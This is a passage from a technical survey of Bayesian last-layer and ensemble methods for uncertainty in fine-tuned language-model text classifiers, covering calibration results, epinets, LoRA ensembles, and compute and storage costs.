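An ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members, because the negative logarithm is convex. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to El Niño forecasts, calls this perhaps their most important property. Averaging can still worsen ECE, because an ensemble of well-calibrated members can be underconfident.

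### A posterior made of a few points

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) that an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average. On this view, the ensemble replaces the posterior with $M$ equally weighted points, each at a posterior peak found by one training run. An ensemble can cover several peaks, while a Gaussian around one trained network covers only one. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an accurate average doesn't require true samples from the posterior.

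The objection is that training looks for peaks in the posterior, so the members are not random draws from it, and adding members does not make the ensemble converge to the true posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) notes that two members may find the same peak, and that peaks given equal weight in the average may have very different posterior probabilities. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) proposes training the members together and adding a force that pushes them apart. According to *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), ensembles trained this way do converge to the posterior.

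Seligmann and colleagues tested how close several methods come to the posterior. They compared each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that samples from the posterior itself. The distance in the table is zero when two methods give identical probabilities.

| Method | Distance from reference | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.172 | 92.5% | 0.045 |
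| Last-layer Laplace | 0.169 | 92.4% | 0.040 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 94.4% | 0.010 |
| SWAG (explained below) | 0.130 | 92.1% | 0.042 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 0.107 | 94.0% | 0.099 |
| Reference samples | 0 | 90.3% | 0.069 |

The ensemble of SWAG models came closest to the reference posterior samples but had the highest ECE, because it was underconfident. The plain deep ensemble was further from the samples but much better calibrated. Other researchers doubt that the samples represent the posterior faithfully, so the methods' distances from the true posterior are uncertain. Even so, whether a method counts as Bayesian seems a poor guide to its calibration.

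### Measuring disagreement with mutual information

The epistemic part of the entropy decomposition, which is the total entropy minus the members' average, is also called the mutual information between the weights and the label. Suppose five members give two reviews these probabilities of being positive:

| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.40, 0.20 |
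| Average probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Average entropy | 0.88 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.42 bits |

The ensemble gives both reviews the same confidence, but its members disagree only about review B.

Mutual information also measures how much learning the true label would, on average, reduce uncertainty about which member to believe. The five members start with equal weights, so the entropy is 2.32 bits. If review B were positive, Bayes' rule would multiply each member's weight by the probability it gave to "positive", and the entropy would fall by 0.19 bits. If the review were negative, the entropy would fall by 0.95 bits, because a negative label would count heavily against three members. Weighting these two reductions by 70% and 30% gives 0.42 bits. For review A, neither label would change the members' relative weights.

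### Whole models, adapters and heads

In a full ensemble, every member has its own copy of all the weights. Members that start from random weights can end up with very different ones, but fine-tuned members all start from the same pre-trained model. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this shared starting point is largely why ensembles barely helped their fine-tuned DistilBERT classifiers. It cannot be the whole explanation, because ensembling clearly helped their image networks, which also started from shared pre-trained weights.

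A LoRA ensemble keeps one copy of the pre-trained weights and trains a separate set of small matrices for each member. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) builds one on LLaMA-13B, where each member takes 30 MB of storage, compared with 25 GB for the full model. LoRA adds $\alpha BA$ to a weight matrix, where $A$ and $B$ are the small matrices. Each member starts with a random $A$ and with $B$ at zero, so before training they all compute the same function as the pre-trained model. They diverge during training because their different $A$ matrices and batch orders lead to different updates.

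Training several heads on one frozen backbone is the ensemble method that takes the least compute. The members' predictions can differ only because their heads differ, and if the heads are linear, ordinary training removes those differences.

### Why retrained linear heads become identical

With frozen features and weight decay, the loss $L$ of a linear head has only one minimum. To see why, move the weights $W$ in any direction $V$. The logits of text $i$ then change in the direction $V\phi_i$, and the second derivative of the loss is

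$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Var}_{c \sim p_i}\big[(V\phi_i)_c\big] + \lambda \lVert V\rVert^2$$

The variance is over classes drawn with the head's own probabilities $p_i$. A variance is never negative, so the curvature is at least $\lambda$ in every direction and at every point. Only one head can therefore have the lowest loss, because the head halfway between two such heads would have a lower one.

Members need not even reach the minimum $\hat{W}$ exactly. Because the curvature is at least $\lambda$,

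$$L(W) \ge L(\hat{W}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W - \hat{W}\rVert^2$$

so a head whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum lies within $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda}$ of $\hat{W}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that distance is 0.14. In the film review example, the irony weight has a posterior standard deviation of 1, but an ensemble of linear heads would agree almost perfectly about irony, and its mutual information would wrongly suggest that the data had settled the question.

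Stopping early preserves some disagreement. Since the irony feature is always zero in training, only weight decay affects the irony weight, and each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies it by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.001, 37% of the random starting value remains after 1,000 steps and almost none after 10,000. Without weight decay, the starting value would not change. The spread therefore depends on the initialisation and the training schedule, which people usually choose for other reasons.

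### Resampled data and random priors

The bootstrap creates disagreement more deliberately, by training each head on $N$ texts drawn with replacement from the original $N$. Another way is to give each head its own random prior. The penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - a\rVert^2$ then pulls each head's weights $w$ towards its own anchor $a$, drawn from the prior, instead of towards zero as weight decay normally does. The table compares these options on the film classifier with 100 sincere reviews, a praise weight of 2 and $\lambda = 1$.

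| How the heads differ | Standard deviation of praise weight | Standard deviation of irony weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only, trained to convergence | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap | about 0.25 | 0 |
| Random anchors | 0.09 | 1 |
| Bootstrap and random anchors | about 0.27 | 1 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.30 | 1 |

The bootstrap cannot produce disagreement about irony, because no resample of sincere reviews contains an ironic one. Random anchors do produce it, since nothing in the data pulls the irony weight away from its anchor. For linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a combination of random anchors and noisy targets gives exact posterior samples. Add fresh noise $\varepsilon_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$ to every target and minimise the penalised squared error:

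$$w = A^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi_i(y_i + \varepsilon_i) + \lambda a\Big), \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top + \lambda I$$

The noise contributes $\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top$ to the covariance of the bracket, and the anchor contributes $\lambda I$. Their sum is $A$, so the covariance of $w$ is $A^{-1}AA^{-1} = A^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022), Pearce and colleagues modified neural network ensembles to obtain approximate posterior samples.

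With a softmax, the bootstrap can fail badly on features from a fine-tuned backbone, because they often separate the training classes perfectly. If the labels of all 100 sincere reviews match their praise feature, every resample gives the same loss and every head ends with the same praise weight, although the exact posterior for that weight, with $\lambda = 0.1$, has a standard deviation of 1.5. A Laplace head takes one training run and is therefore hard to improve on with an ensemble of linear heads. Ensembles add more when their members differ in something that the Laplace head holds fixed, such as a hidden layer or the backbone.

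### Dropout, DropConnect and SWAG in the head

Three other methods get many heads from a single training run. Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability $r$ during training and divides the others by $1-r$ to keep the average unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this at prediction time and averages the probabilities over several random passes. If only the head uses dropout, the variance of a logit is

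$$\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j w_j^2\phi_j^2$$

This formula contains no term for the number of training texts or for how well they cover a direction. With $r = 0.1$ and weights (2, 0), the logit variance is 1.0 for plain praise, which has features (1.5, 0), and 0.44 for ironic praise, which has features (1, 1). Dropout therefore assigns more uncertainty to plain praise, the familiar review. Removing the irony feature doesn't change the logit because its weight is zero.

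DropConnect sets individual weights to zero, while dropout sets whole features to zero. In a head with a single logit, each feature has only one weight, so the two methods are identical. With more classes, dropout removes a feature from every logit at once, while DropConnect removes it from each logit independently. Each logit has the same variance either way, but dropout makes the logits vary together, so the probabilities differ. DropConnect has the same problem with the irony weight.

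SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) saves the weights periodically in the last epochs of training and fits a Gaussian to them. The Gaussian's mean is the average of the saved weights, and its covariance combines the variance of each weight with a low-rank estimate of the correlations between weights. SWAG samples heads from this Gaussian to make predictions.

For a linear head, the saved weights scatter around the single minimum because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Take one direction in which the average loss has curvature $h$ and single-text gradients have variance $c$. With step size $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the variance $v$ of the weights settles where

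$$v = (1-\eta h)^2\, v + \frac{\eta^2 c}{B}, \qquad \text{so} \quad v \approx \frac{\eta c}{2hB}$$

For a well-calibrated head with little weight decay, $c$ is close to $h$, and the variance is about $\eta/2B$, whether there are 100 training texts or 100,000. In directions that no text covers, the gradient has no noise, and the variance falls to zero once weight decay has removed the starting value. The learning rate therefore determines most of the spread, although people don't normally choose it with uncertainty in mind.

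Langevin sampling corrects this by adding noise of a known size to each step. With the gradient of the full loss $L$, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla L(w) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

For the irony weight, weight decay and this noise balance at a variance of about $1/\lambda$, which is correct. Inoshita and Ueno used a method from this family to draw their 30 samples of an emotion head. Such methods need small steps and long runs to sample accurately.

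Seligmann and colleagues tested dropout and SWAG on a DistilBERT fine-tuned to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews by reviewers not seen in training. An ordinary model had an ECE of 0.067. Dropout throughout the network reduced it to 0.020, but dropout only in the head left it at 0.069. SWAG gave 0.032 for the whole network and 0.048 for the head alone. The head had two layers, so the linear formulas above don't apply exactly, but most of dropout's benefit came from applying it to the backbone.

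### Epistemic neural networks

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, represent disagreement without storing separate members. An epistemic neural network takes a random vector $z$, called the index, as an extra input. Each value of $z$ gives a different prediction for the same text, much as each member of an ensemble does. Their main example is the epinet, a small network added to an ordinary classifier:

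$$f(x, z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{ordinary logits}} + \underbrace{\sigma^L(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{trained}} + \underbrace{\sigma^P(\phi(x), z)}_{\text{fixed and random}}$$

Training draws several values of $z$ for each batch and minimises the usual cross-entropy averaged over them. The fixed part $\sigma^P$ makes the predictions vary with $z$ from the start. The trained part learns to cancel variation that would contradict the labels, but only on texts similar to the training data, so the variation remains elsewhere. The fixed part thus serves the same purpose as the random anchors above. The gradient from the epinet stops at the features, so training the epinet does not alter the backbone.

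Osband and colleagues prove that a linear epinet for regression, trained with suitably perturbed targets, approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the index gets longer. But an epinet need not correspond to any distribution over the original classifier's weights, so they do not call it a Bayesian neural network.

They judge it mainly by joint predictions, which assign probabilities to the labels of several inputs together. Suppose a classifier gives a drawing a 50% chance of being labelled "rabbit" and a 50% chance of "duck". If people disagree about the drawing, two independent labels will differ half the time. If everyone agrees but the classifier has not learned the answer, the two labels will always match. The probabilities for a single label are the same in both cases, so only a joint prediction can distinguish them.

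On ImageNet, an epinet on a frozen network gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. But it hardly changed the NLL of single predictions. This matters for a text classifier that labels one text at a time, because ECE and NLL measure only single predictions. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) also reports much better joint predictions from epinets in its tests on images.

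Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, used the epinet to choose which texts to label. They fine-tuned BERT on eight classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Training repeated the following steps:

1. Draw 40 candidate texts at random from the training set.
2. Predict each one with several values of $z$, and compute how much its class probabilities vary.
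3. Reveal the labels of the four texts that vary most, and train on them.

On average across the tasks, this matched the performance of BERT trained on all the labels while using about half of them. Choosing texts by the entropy of a single prediction did not reach that level on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence implies another, probably because entropy also selects ambiguous texts, and labelling those improves the model little. Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, but they required more computation.

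The saving came from the choice of texts, since the epinet did worse than the ordinary model on many tasks when texts were chosen at random. The experiment is good evidence that the epinet's variation reflects what BERT has yet to learn, but it did not measure calibration. In the same experiment, adding a hidden layer to the head did not help the ordinary model, dropout or ensembles. A non-linear head allows its members to differ, but that alone may not improve the result.

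### What LoRA ensembles found on larger models

In a LoRA ensemble, the members' predictions differ because their backbones differ. Wang and colleagues trained five members on multiple-choice questions. They attached the LoRA matrices to the attention layers, so the members had different features but the same vocabulary layer. For comparison, they froze the backbone and retrained only the rows of the vocabulary layer for the answer letters, several times with different random seeds.

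| Questions | Accuracy, LoRA ensemble | Accuracy, last-layer ensemble | ECE, LoRA ensemble | ECE, last-layer ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 83% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 48% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC, easy | 86% | 72% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC, challenge | 69% | 48% | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 60% | 46% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU, STEM | 41% | 32% | 0.40 | 0.25 |

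The last-layer ensemble was much less accurate on every dataset but had a lower ECE on four of the six. Averaging probably contributed little to either result. The ensemble's members all started from the same pre-trained weights and had a convex loss, so they could differ only through the order of the data and incomplete training. The comparison mostly shows that LLaMA-13B's frozen features were not good enough for these questions. It gives little evidence about a Bayesian head on a backbone already fine-tuned for the task.

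The ensemble usually had considerably better accuracy and ECE than single LoRA members, while Monte Carlo dropout with five passes helped only slightly. Different batch orders contributed more to the ensemble's gain than different starting matrices, although either was enough on its own. Despite averaging, NLL still rose sharply on the smallest datasets, which had about 400 training questions. Very strong weight decay on the $B$ matrices prevented this rise, and combining it with the ensemble gave the best NLL.

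In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) gave the method an explicitly Bayesian form and applied it to Mistral-7B. They used a Gaussian prior centred on the pre-trained weights, which amounts to a penalty on $\lVert BA\rVert^2$, and treated the ensemble as a posterior with a sharp peak at each member. They trained five members, each with 3.4 million trainable weights, on questions from CommonsenseQA or one of the two MMLU subjects.

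After a few epochs, NLL and ECE began to rise but accuracy did not fall, so the members were becoming more confident in their wrong answers. On CommonsenseQA, with 9,741 training questions, the ensemble's NLL rose much less than a single member's because the members were confident in different answers. On the two MMLU subjects, with about 400 training questions each, the ensemble did no better than a single member. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to rapid overfitting on so little data. This result is discouraging because overconfidence tends to be worst with small training sets.

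The learning rate may also explain the difference from Wang and colleagues, who saw gains on the same two subjects. On those subjects, Balabanov and Linander used a rate 40 times lower and half as many epochs, so their ensemble members probably stayed closer together. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of ensembling could disappear when they stopped training very early.

Balabanov and Linander also used mutual information to measure how much the members disagreed about each question. Members trained on CommonsenseQA disagreed more about MMLU questions than about new CommonsenseQA questions, as one would hope, though the mutual information values for the two sets overlapped a lot. Members trained on MMLU's STEM questions disagreed more about new STEM questions than about questions from the other two subjects, which they had not trained on. Disagreement therefore partly reflected how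 hard a subject was for the model, so high mutual information does not necessarily mean that a text is unlike the training data.

Neither study compared its ensemble with a temperature-scaled single model, which might have matched some of the improvement in ECE but not the gains in accuracy.

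## What do Bayesian heads cost in training, memory and inference?

A Bayesian head usually adds little to the resources a language model needs, because the backbone does nearly all the computation and a head-only method runs it only once per text. The head can require extra computation during training, fitting after training, storage for the posterior and more time per prediction. A Laplace head leaves training unchanged but needs fitting afterwards, while a variational head adds computation during training. A deep ensemble multiplies training computation, storage and prediction time by the number of members.

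### How the cost grows with features and classes

The table gives the largest terms for a head with $d$ features and $K$ classes. It leaves out constant factors and the backbone's computation. Laplace heads process each training text once, while the other heads process it in every epoch.

| Head | Training or fitting | Storage | Prediction, per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-estimate | $Kd$ per text | $Kd$ | $Kd$ |
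| Laplace, full covariance | $K^2d^2$ per text, then $(Kd)^3$ once | $K^2d^2$ | $K^2d^2$ |
| Laplace, KFAC | $d^2 + K^2$ per text, then $d^3 + K^3$ once | $d^2 + K^2$ | $d^2 + K^2$ |
| Laplace, diagonal | $Kd$ per text | $Kd$ | $Kd$ |
| Bayes by Backprop or diagonal VBLL | $Kd$ per text | $Kd$ | $Kd$ |
| VBLL, one dense covariance per class | $Kd^2$ per text | $Kd^2$ | $Kd^2$ |
| Variational filter, one shared covariance | $d^2 + Kd$ per text, plus $d^3 + Kd^2$ per batch | $d^2$ | $d^2 + Kd$ |
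| $M$ separate linear heads | $MKd$ per text | $MKd$ | $MKd$ |

The cubic terms come from inverting or factorising matrices, and they are small next to the computation in a large backbone. With 4,096 features and five classes, the full covariance has 20,480 rows, and inverting it takes about 4.3 trillion multiplications. A backbone with 8 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or 1.6 trillion for a text of 200 tokens. The inversion takes about as much computation as classifying three such texts.

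Most of the time spent fitting a Laplace head goes into the extra forward pass that collects the training features. A training step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so this pass needs about a third as much as an epoch of full fine-tuning. Saving the features takes 16 KB per text at $d = 4{,}096$, or 410 MB for 25,000 reviews. Anyone who saves them can refit or retrain the head without running the backbone again.

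### Storage for three sizes of head

The next table shows the storage needed for three heads at four bytes per number. The smallest is a two-class head on a BERT-sized encoder. The middle one sorts texts into five classes using features from a decoder with 7 or 8 billion weights. The largest is a vocabulary layer with 32,000 tokens, like that of Llama-2-7B.

| Covariance | $d=768$, $K=2$ | $d=4{,}096$, $K=5$ | $d=4{,}096$, $K=32{,}000$ |
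|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 6 KB | 82 KB | 524 MB |
| One shared by all classes | 2.4 MB | 67 MB | 67 MB |
| KFAC | 2.4 MB | 67 MB | 4.2 GB |
| One dense covariance per class | 4.7 MB | 336 MB | 2.1 TB |
| Full | 9.4 MB | 1.7 GB | 69 PB |

The encoder head's full covariance is tiny, so saving space doesn't require a cruder approximation. For the five-class decoder head, the full covariance takes 1.7 GB, which is noticeable but manageable beside a backbone that takes about 16 GB at 16-bit precision. Inverting the matrix in double precision, which is safer when the prior precision is small, temporarily needs twice as much memory.

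A full covariance for the vocabulary layer would need 69 million GB, which is infeasible. If the task only requires choosing between four answer letters, a user can keep just the layer's four rows for those letters, and their full covariance takes 1.1 GB.

Covariance matrices are symmetric, so about half of each one is redundant. In VBLL, Harrison and colleagues store each class's covariance as a triangular matrix $P$ with $S = PP^\top$, which reduces the 336 MB to 168 MB and guarantees that no variance is negative. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores a gradient and two running averages for each trainable parameter, which raises the 168 MB to about 670 MB. This head would have 42 million trainable parameters, about twelve times as many as each LoRA member in Balabanov and Linander's ensemble.

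The filter of Marković and colleagues shares one covariance matrix between all classes, so the size of the matrix doesn't depend on $K$. Even if only one triangle of the matrix is stored, it takes less memory than VBLL's per-class diagonals only when there are more than about $d/2$ classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,280 features, the filter stores 0.82 million numbers for its covariance and diagonal VBLL stores 1.28 million. For a text classifier with five classes and 4,096 features, diagonal VBLL needs 82 KB, compared with 34 MB for the filter.

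When a head has fewer training texts than features, it can avoid the large matrix altogether. For a two-class Laplace head, put the training features into a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per text, and the values of $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. A standard matrix identity then gives the logit variance as

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\lVert\phi\rVert^2 - (\Phi\phi)^\top\big(\lambda D^{-1} + \Phi\Phi^\top\big)^{-1}\Phi\phi\Big]$$

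This result is exact, and it requires inverting a matrix with one row per training text instead of one per feature. With 150 texts and 4,096 features, the head stores about 2.5 MB instead of 67 MB.

### Why sampling only the head is cheap

The features stay the same, so each extra sample from a head needs only new logits, not another pass through the backbone. The table compares the computation for one 200-token text with an 8-billion-weight backbone and the five-class head.

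| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| One pass through the backbone | 1.6 trillion |
| Mean logits | 20,480 |
| Covariance of the five logits, KFAC | 17 million |
| Covariance of the five logits, full | 420 million |
| 1,000 samples of the five logits | 25,000 |

Even with a full covariance and 1,000 samples, the head adds less than 0.03% to the arithmetic. That share shrinks as the text gets longer, because only the backbone's arithmetic grows with length.

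A five-member deep ensemble runs five backbones and needs about 8 trillion multiplications. Monte Carlo dropout throughout the backbone needs a new pass for every sample, because a random change in an early layer affects every later layer. Each member of a LoRA ensemble also needs its own pass. Running the members on separate machines at the same time shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Bayesian neural networks usually use 10 or 20 samples, according to Daxberger and colleagues, while drawing thousands is practical with a Bayesian head.

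Daxberger and colleagues measured training and prediction times on small image classifiers relative to an ordinary network, without naming the hardware. A last-layer Laplace head with the closed-form probit formula took essentially the same time per prediction as the ordinary network, and sampling its logits took about 20% longer. Deep ensembles, variational inference over the whole network and a Monte Carlo sampling method took two to five times as long as the ordinary network in both training and prediction. SWAG almost doubled training time, and its predictions with 30 samples took more than ten times as long. The 20% overhead from sampling logits would probably be much smaller for a large language model, whose backbone takes up far more of the total time.

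The covariance structure can affect prediction time more when every weight is uncertain. In another of their tests, a small network made predictions on clothing images using 100 samples of all its weights. This took 29.5 seconds with a diagonal covariance, 30.6 with KFAC and 62.8 with a full covariance.

They also calculated the memory that each method needs for an image network with about 2.7 million weights:

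| Method | What it stores | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | One set of weights | 11 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | One set of weights and two small matrices | 12 MB |
| Variational inference, whole network | A mean and a variance for each weight | 22 MB |
| Deep ensemble | Five sets of weights | 55 MB |
| Monte Carlo sampling | Twelve sets of weights | 132 MB |
| SWAG | Forty sets of weights | 440 MB |

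Storage also limited SWAG in Seligmann and colleagues' text experiments. They normally saved 30 sets of weights, but only 10 for a toxic-comment classifier. A DistilBERT model has about 66 million weights, so each saved copy takes about 265 MB and 30 copies take about 8 GB. Applying SWAG to the head alone would avoid this problem.

### Measured training times on text

Seligmann and colleagues also timed fine-tuning DistilBERT on two text datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning took about 60 minutes on an Nvidia A100 for CivilComments, which contains toxic and harmless online comments, and about 90 minutes on an H100 for Amazon reviews. The table gives training times relative to those runs.

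| Method | CivilComments | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SWAG | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Last-layer iVON | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Last-layer Bayes by Backprop doubled the training time, which is surprising because a DistilBERT head is too small to add that much computation. A likely cause is that the variational methods could not use mixed precision, which speeds up training by doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, so the entire backbone trained more slowly. This is a limitation of the implementation, and better software might remove most of the extra time.

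iVON, a variational method that uses second-order information to adjust its Gaussian, had the same handicap but took about three times as long as Bayes by Backprop. Its own algorithm or implementation must account for the rest. On these two datasets, it took longer than training five separate models.

Harrison and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead for VBLL. On an Nvidia T4, one training step of a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 took 0.321 seconds with an ordinary head, 0.338 seconds with VBLL (about 5% more) and 0.364 seconds with the generative version of VBLL (about 13% more). They had not optimised their code carefully and regard these increases as upper limits. These times are probably a better guide than the DistilBERT times to the inherent overhead of a variational head, although they come from an image model.

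### The filter's shorter fine-tuning run

A Bayesian head can also reduce total training time if the model needs fewer examples to reach the same quality. Marković and colleagues fine-tuned their largest DINOv3 image backbone on ImageNet, using Nvidia A100 and AMD MI300A processors. The runs with an ordinary head lasted two epochs and took 17.4 hours. Their final accuracy, NLL and Brier score, after temperature scaling, were the target for the other heads.

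The variational filter reached all three values after 8.7 hours and 0.95 epochs on average. Across five runs, it was between 1.7 and 2.3 times as fast as ordinary training. No VBLL run reached the target within its two epochs, which took 18.1 hours.

Each training step took roughly 5% longer with the filter than with the ordinary head: the times work out to about 9.2 hours per epoch, compared with 8.7. The filter still saved training time overall because it learned more from each image. Marković and colleagues attribute its early lead to its closed-form updates, which make the head useful before gradient descent has had time to train an ordinary one.

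Halving the training time also depends on stopping once the filter matches the ordinary model's final quality. Training the filter for the full two epochs would produce a better model but save no time. The ordinary runs followed a schedule planned for two epochs, and a shorter schedule might have brought them close to that quality sooner. The result may not hold for text, particularly for fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, where training is already short and overfitting is the larger problem.

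They did not report peak memory during training. The backbone's intermediate values accounted for most of it, and the stored states of the filter and VBLL differed in size by less than 2 MB.

### Tuning and validation data

The time for a single run can understate the total time a method takes if it needs several runs to find good settings. A Laplace head can reuse the same trained model and the same curvature for every candidate prior precision. Each new value needs at most another matrix inversion, and KFAC avoids even that once the software has computed the eigenvectors of the two factors.

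A variational head needs retraining for every new prior or KL weight. On frozen features this takes little time, but with joint training each setting requires another fine-tuning run. On the Amazon reviews, trying four KL weights with last-layer Bayes by Backprop would take about 12 hours at the measured speed, whereas trying four prior precisions with a Laplace head would require only one 90-minute run.

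VBLL adds a prior on the weights and another on the noise in the logits. Harrison and colleagues found that simple defaults worked reasonably well for the weight prior, but that the noise prior needed more careful tuning in the generative version, often together with the strength of weight decay. They also found that longer training slightly improved calibration, though it takes more compute.

For the ImageNet experiment, Marković and colleagues reduced the computation needed for tuning by searching for settings on runs of about 400,000 images, then rescaling those settings for the full runs of 2.6 million.

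SWAG needs a suitable learning rate for collecting its snapshots. To find one, Daxberger and colleagues tried five values on CIFAR-10 and then five more in a narrower range. Seligmann and colleagues used about 1,600 GPU hours for their full evaluation, about a quarter of them on implementation, testing and tuning.

Labelling validation texts can take longer than the computation. If a person needs one minute per text, 500 texts take more than eight hours, which is longer than training five DistilBERT models on the Amazon reviews. Temperature scaling always requires these labels, but a Laplace head tuned by marginal likelihood does not. Someone who already has validation labels for choosing the learning rate or deciding when to stop training can reuse them for either method, though the results may be slightly optimistic.

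### Available software

Three PyTorch-compatible packages cover most of these methods. The laplace library by Daxberger and colleagues includes all the Laplace variants they compared, so users don't have to write the hundreds of lines of code that an efficient version typically takes. It defaults to KFAC, so someone with a small text classifier has to select the full covariance explicitly.

The original version of laplace computes curvature with two other packages, BackPACK and ASDL, and offers only the covariance structures they support. Users of the library can also run into numerical problems. Seligmann and colleagues used it with KFAC on most of their datasets, but switched to a diagonal covariance for CivilComments because KFAC often made the parameters diverge. Memory was not the constraint, since KFAC for a DistilBERT head takes only a few megabytes.

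The vbll package from Harrison and colleagues provides replacement final layers and their training losses. Unlike laplace, it therefore requires a change to the training code.

The newer probly package, from Hofman and colleagues, is intended for comparing many methods and supports scikit-learn and Flax as well as PyTorch. It converts an existing model into an ensemble, a dropout model or another uncertainty-aware version. It then collects the predictions in a common format, computes their uncertainty and evaluates them, for example by checking calibration or letting the model abstain on its least certain cases. Its benchmark includes VBLL. The same evaluation code applies to every method, which can save considerable work for someone choosing between them.

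## How well calibrated are Bayesian heads on text classification?

When training labels are plentiful, last-layer Bayesian heads have done little to improve calibration on text, and some have made it worse. They look more useful when labels are scarce. The main comparisons date from 2021 to 2024 and mostly use encoders with 66 to 350 million weights, so the results may not apply to the models with billions of weights that people now often fine-tune.

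### Star ratings by familiar and new reviewers

Seligmann and colleagues tested their DistilBERT star-rating classifier on Amazon reviews by people who also appear in the training set and on reviews by new people, a mild distribution shift. The head had two layers, and each Bayesian prediction averaged ten samples. They trained each model six times and built each ensemble from five of the six trained models.

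| Method | Familiar reviewers: accuracy | ECE | NLL | New reviewers: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 67.8% | 0.049 | 0.755 | 65.5% | 0.067 | 0.815 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 67.8% | 0.048 | 0.756 | 65.4% | 0.067 | 0.816 |
| Last-layer dropout | 67.9% | 0.051 | 0.756 | 65.6% | 0.069 | 0.816 |
| Last-layer SWAG | 67.9% | 0.031 | 0.747 | 65.6% | 0.048 | 0.802 |
| Last-layer iVON | 68.4% | 0.037 | 0.737 | 66.1% | 0.053 | 0.794 |
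| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 73.0% | 0.128 | 0.778 | 69.5% | 0.154 | 0.898 |
| Dropout throughout | 67.8% | 0.015 | 0.741 | 65.7% | 0.020 | 0.789 |
| SWAG throughout | 65.8% | 0.047 | 0.807 | 63.9% | 0.032 | 0.840 |
| Deep ensemble | 68.2% | 0.040 | 0.742 | 65.9% | 0.058 | 0.800 |
| Ensemble of Bayes by Backprop models | 74.6% | 0.079 | 0.648 | 70.9% | 0.105 | 0.748 |

Last-layer Laplace and dropout in the head alone gave almost the same results as the point estimate on every measure. Last-layer SWAG and iVON had somewhat lower ECE, but the 95% intervals for single models were often close to ±0.01, so the iVON result could be due to chance. Dropout throughout the network had the lowest ECE in the table and did not reduce accuracy, but it needs ten passes through the backbone for each review.

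With new reviewers, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points for every method, including the Bayesian heads, but average confidence (accuracy minus signed ECE) fell by about one point or less. Whole-network SWAG appears to improve under the shift only because it was underconfident to begin with, so its accuracy fell towards its confidence, which hardly changed.

### Two conflicting results for Laplace heads

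By contrast, Daxberger and colleagues had earlier found last-layer Laplace much better calibrated than the point estimate. They tested it on five datasets from WILDS, a collection designed for studying distribution shift. Two were text datasets (the same Amazon reviews and CivilComments) and three were image datasets. Their conclusion covers all five together, and they published the results as charts without printed values, so the size of the gain on text is uncertain.

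Daxberger and colleagues started from models that the creators of WILDS had published, with five training runs for CivilComments and three for Amazon. Seligmann and colleagues trained their own models, and say that the two sets of results are not directly comparable for this reason. Their training mostly followed the WILDS recipe, but ran for five epochs on Amazon instead of three because validation accuracy was still rising.

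The Laplace approximations also differed. Daxberger and colleagues used a full covariance, chose the prior precision $\lambda$ by NLL on familiar validation texts, and drew 10,000 samples per prediction. Seligmann and colleagues used KFAC on Amazon and a diagonal covariance on CivilComments, with ten samples. They tuned $\lambda$ with the laplace library's functions, but do not say whether these used validation data or the marginal likelihood.

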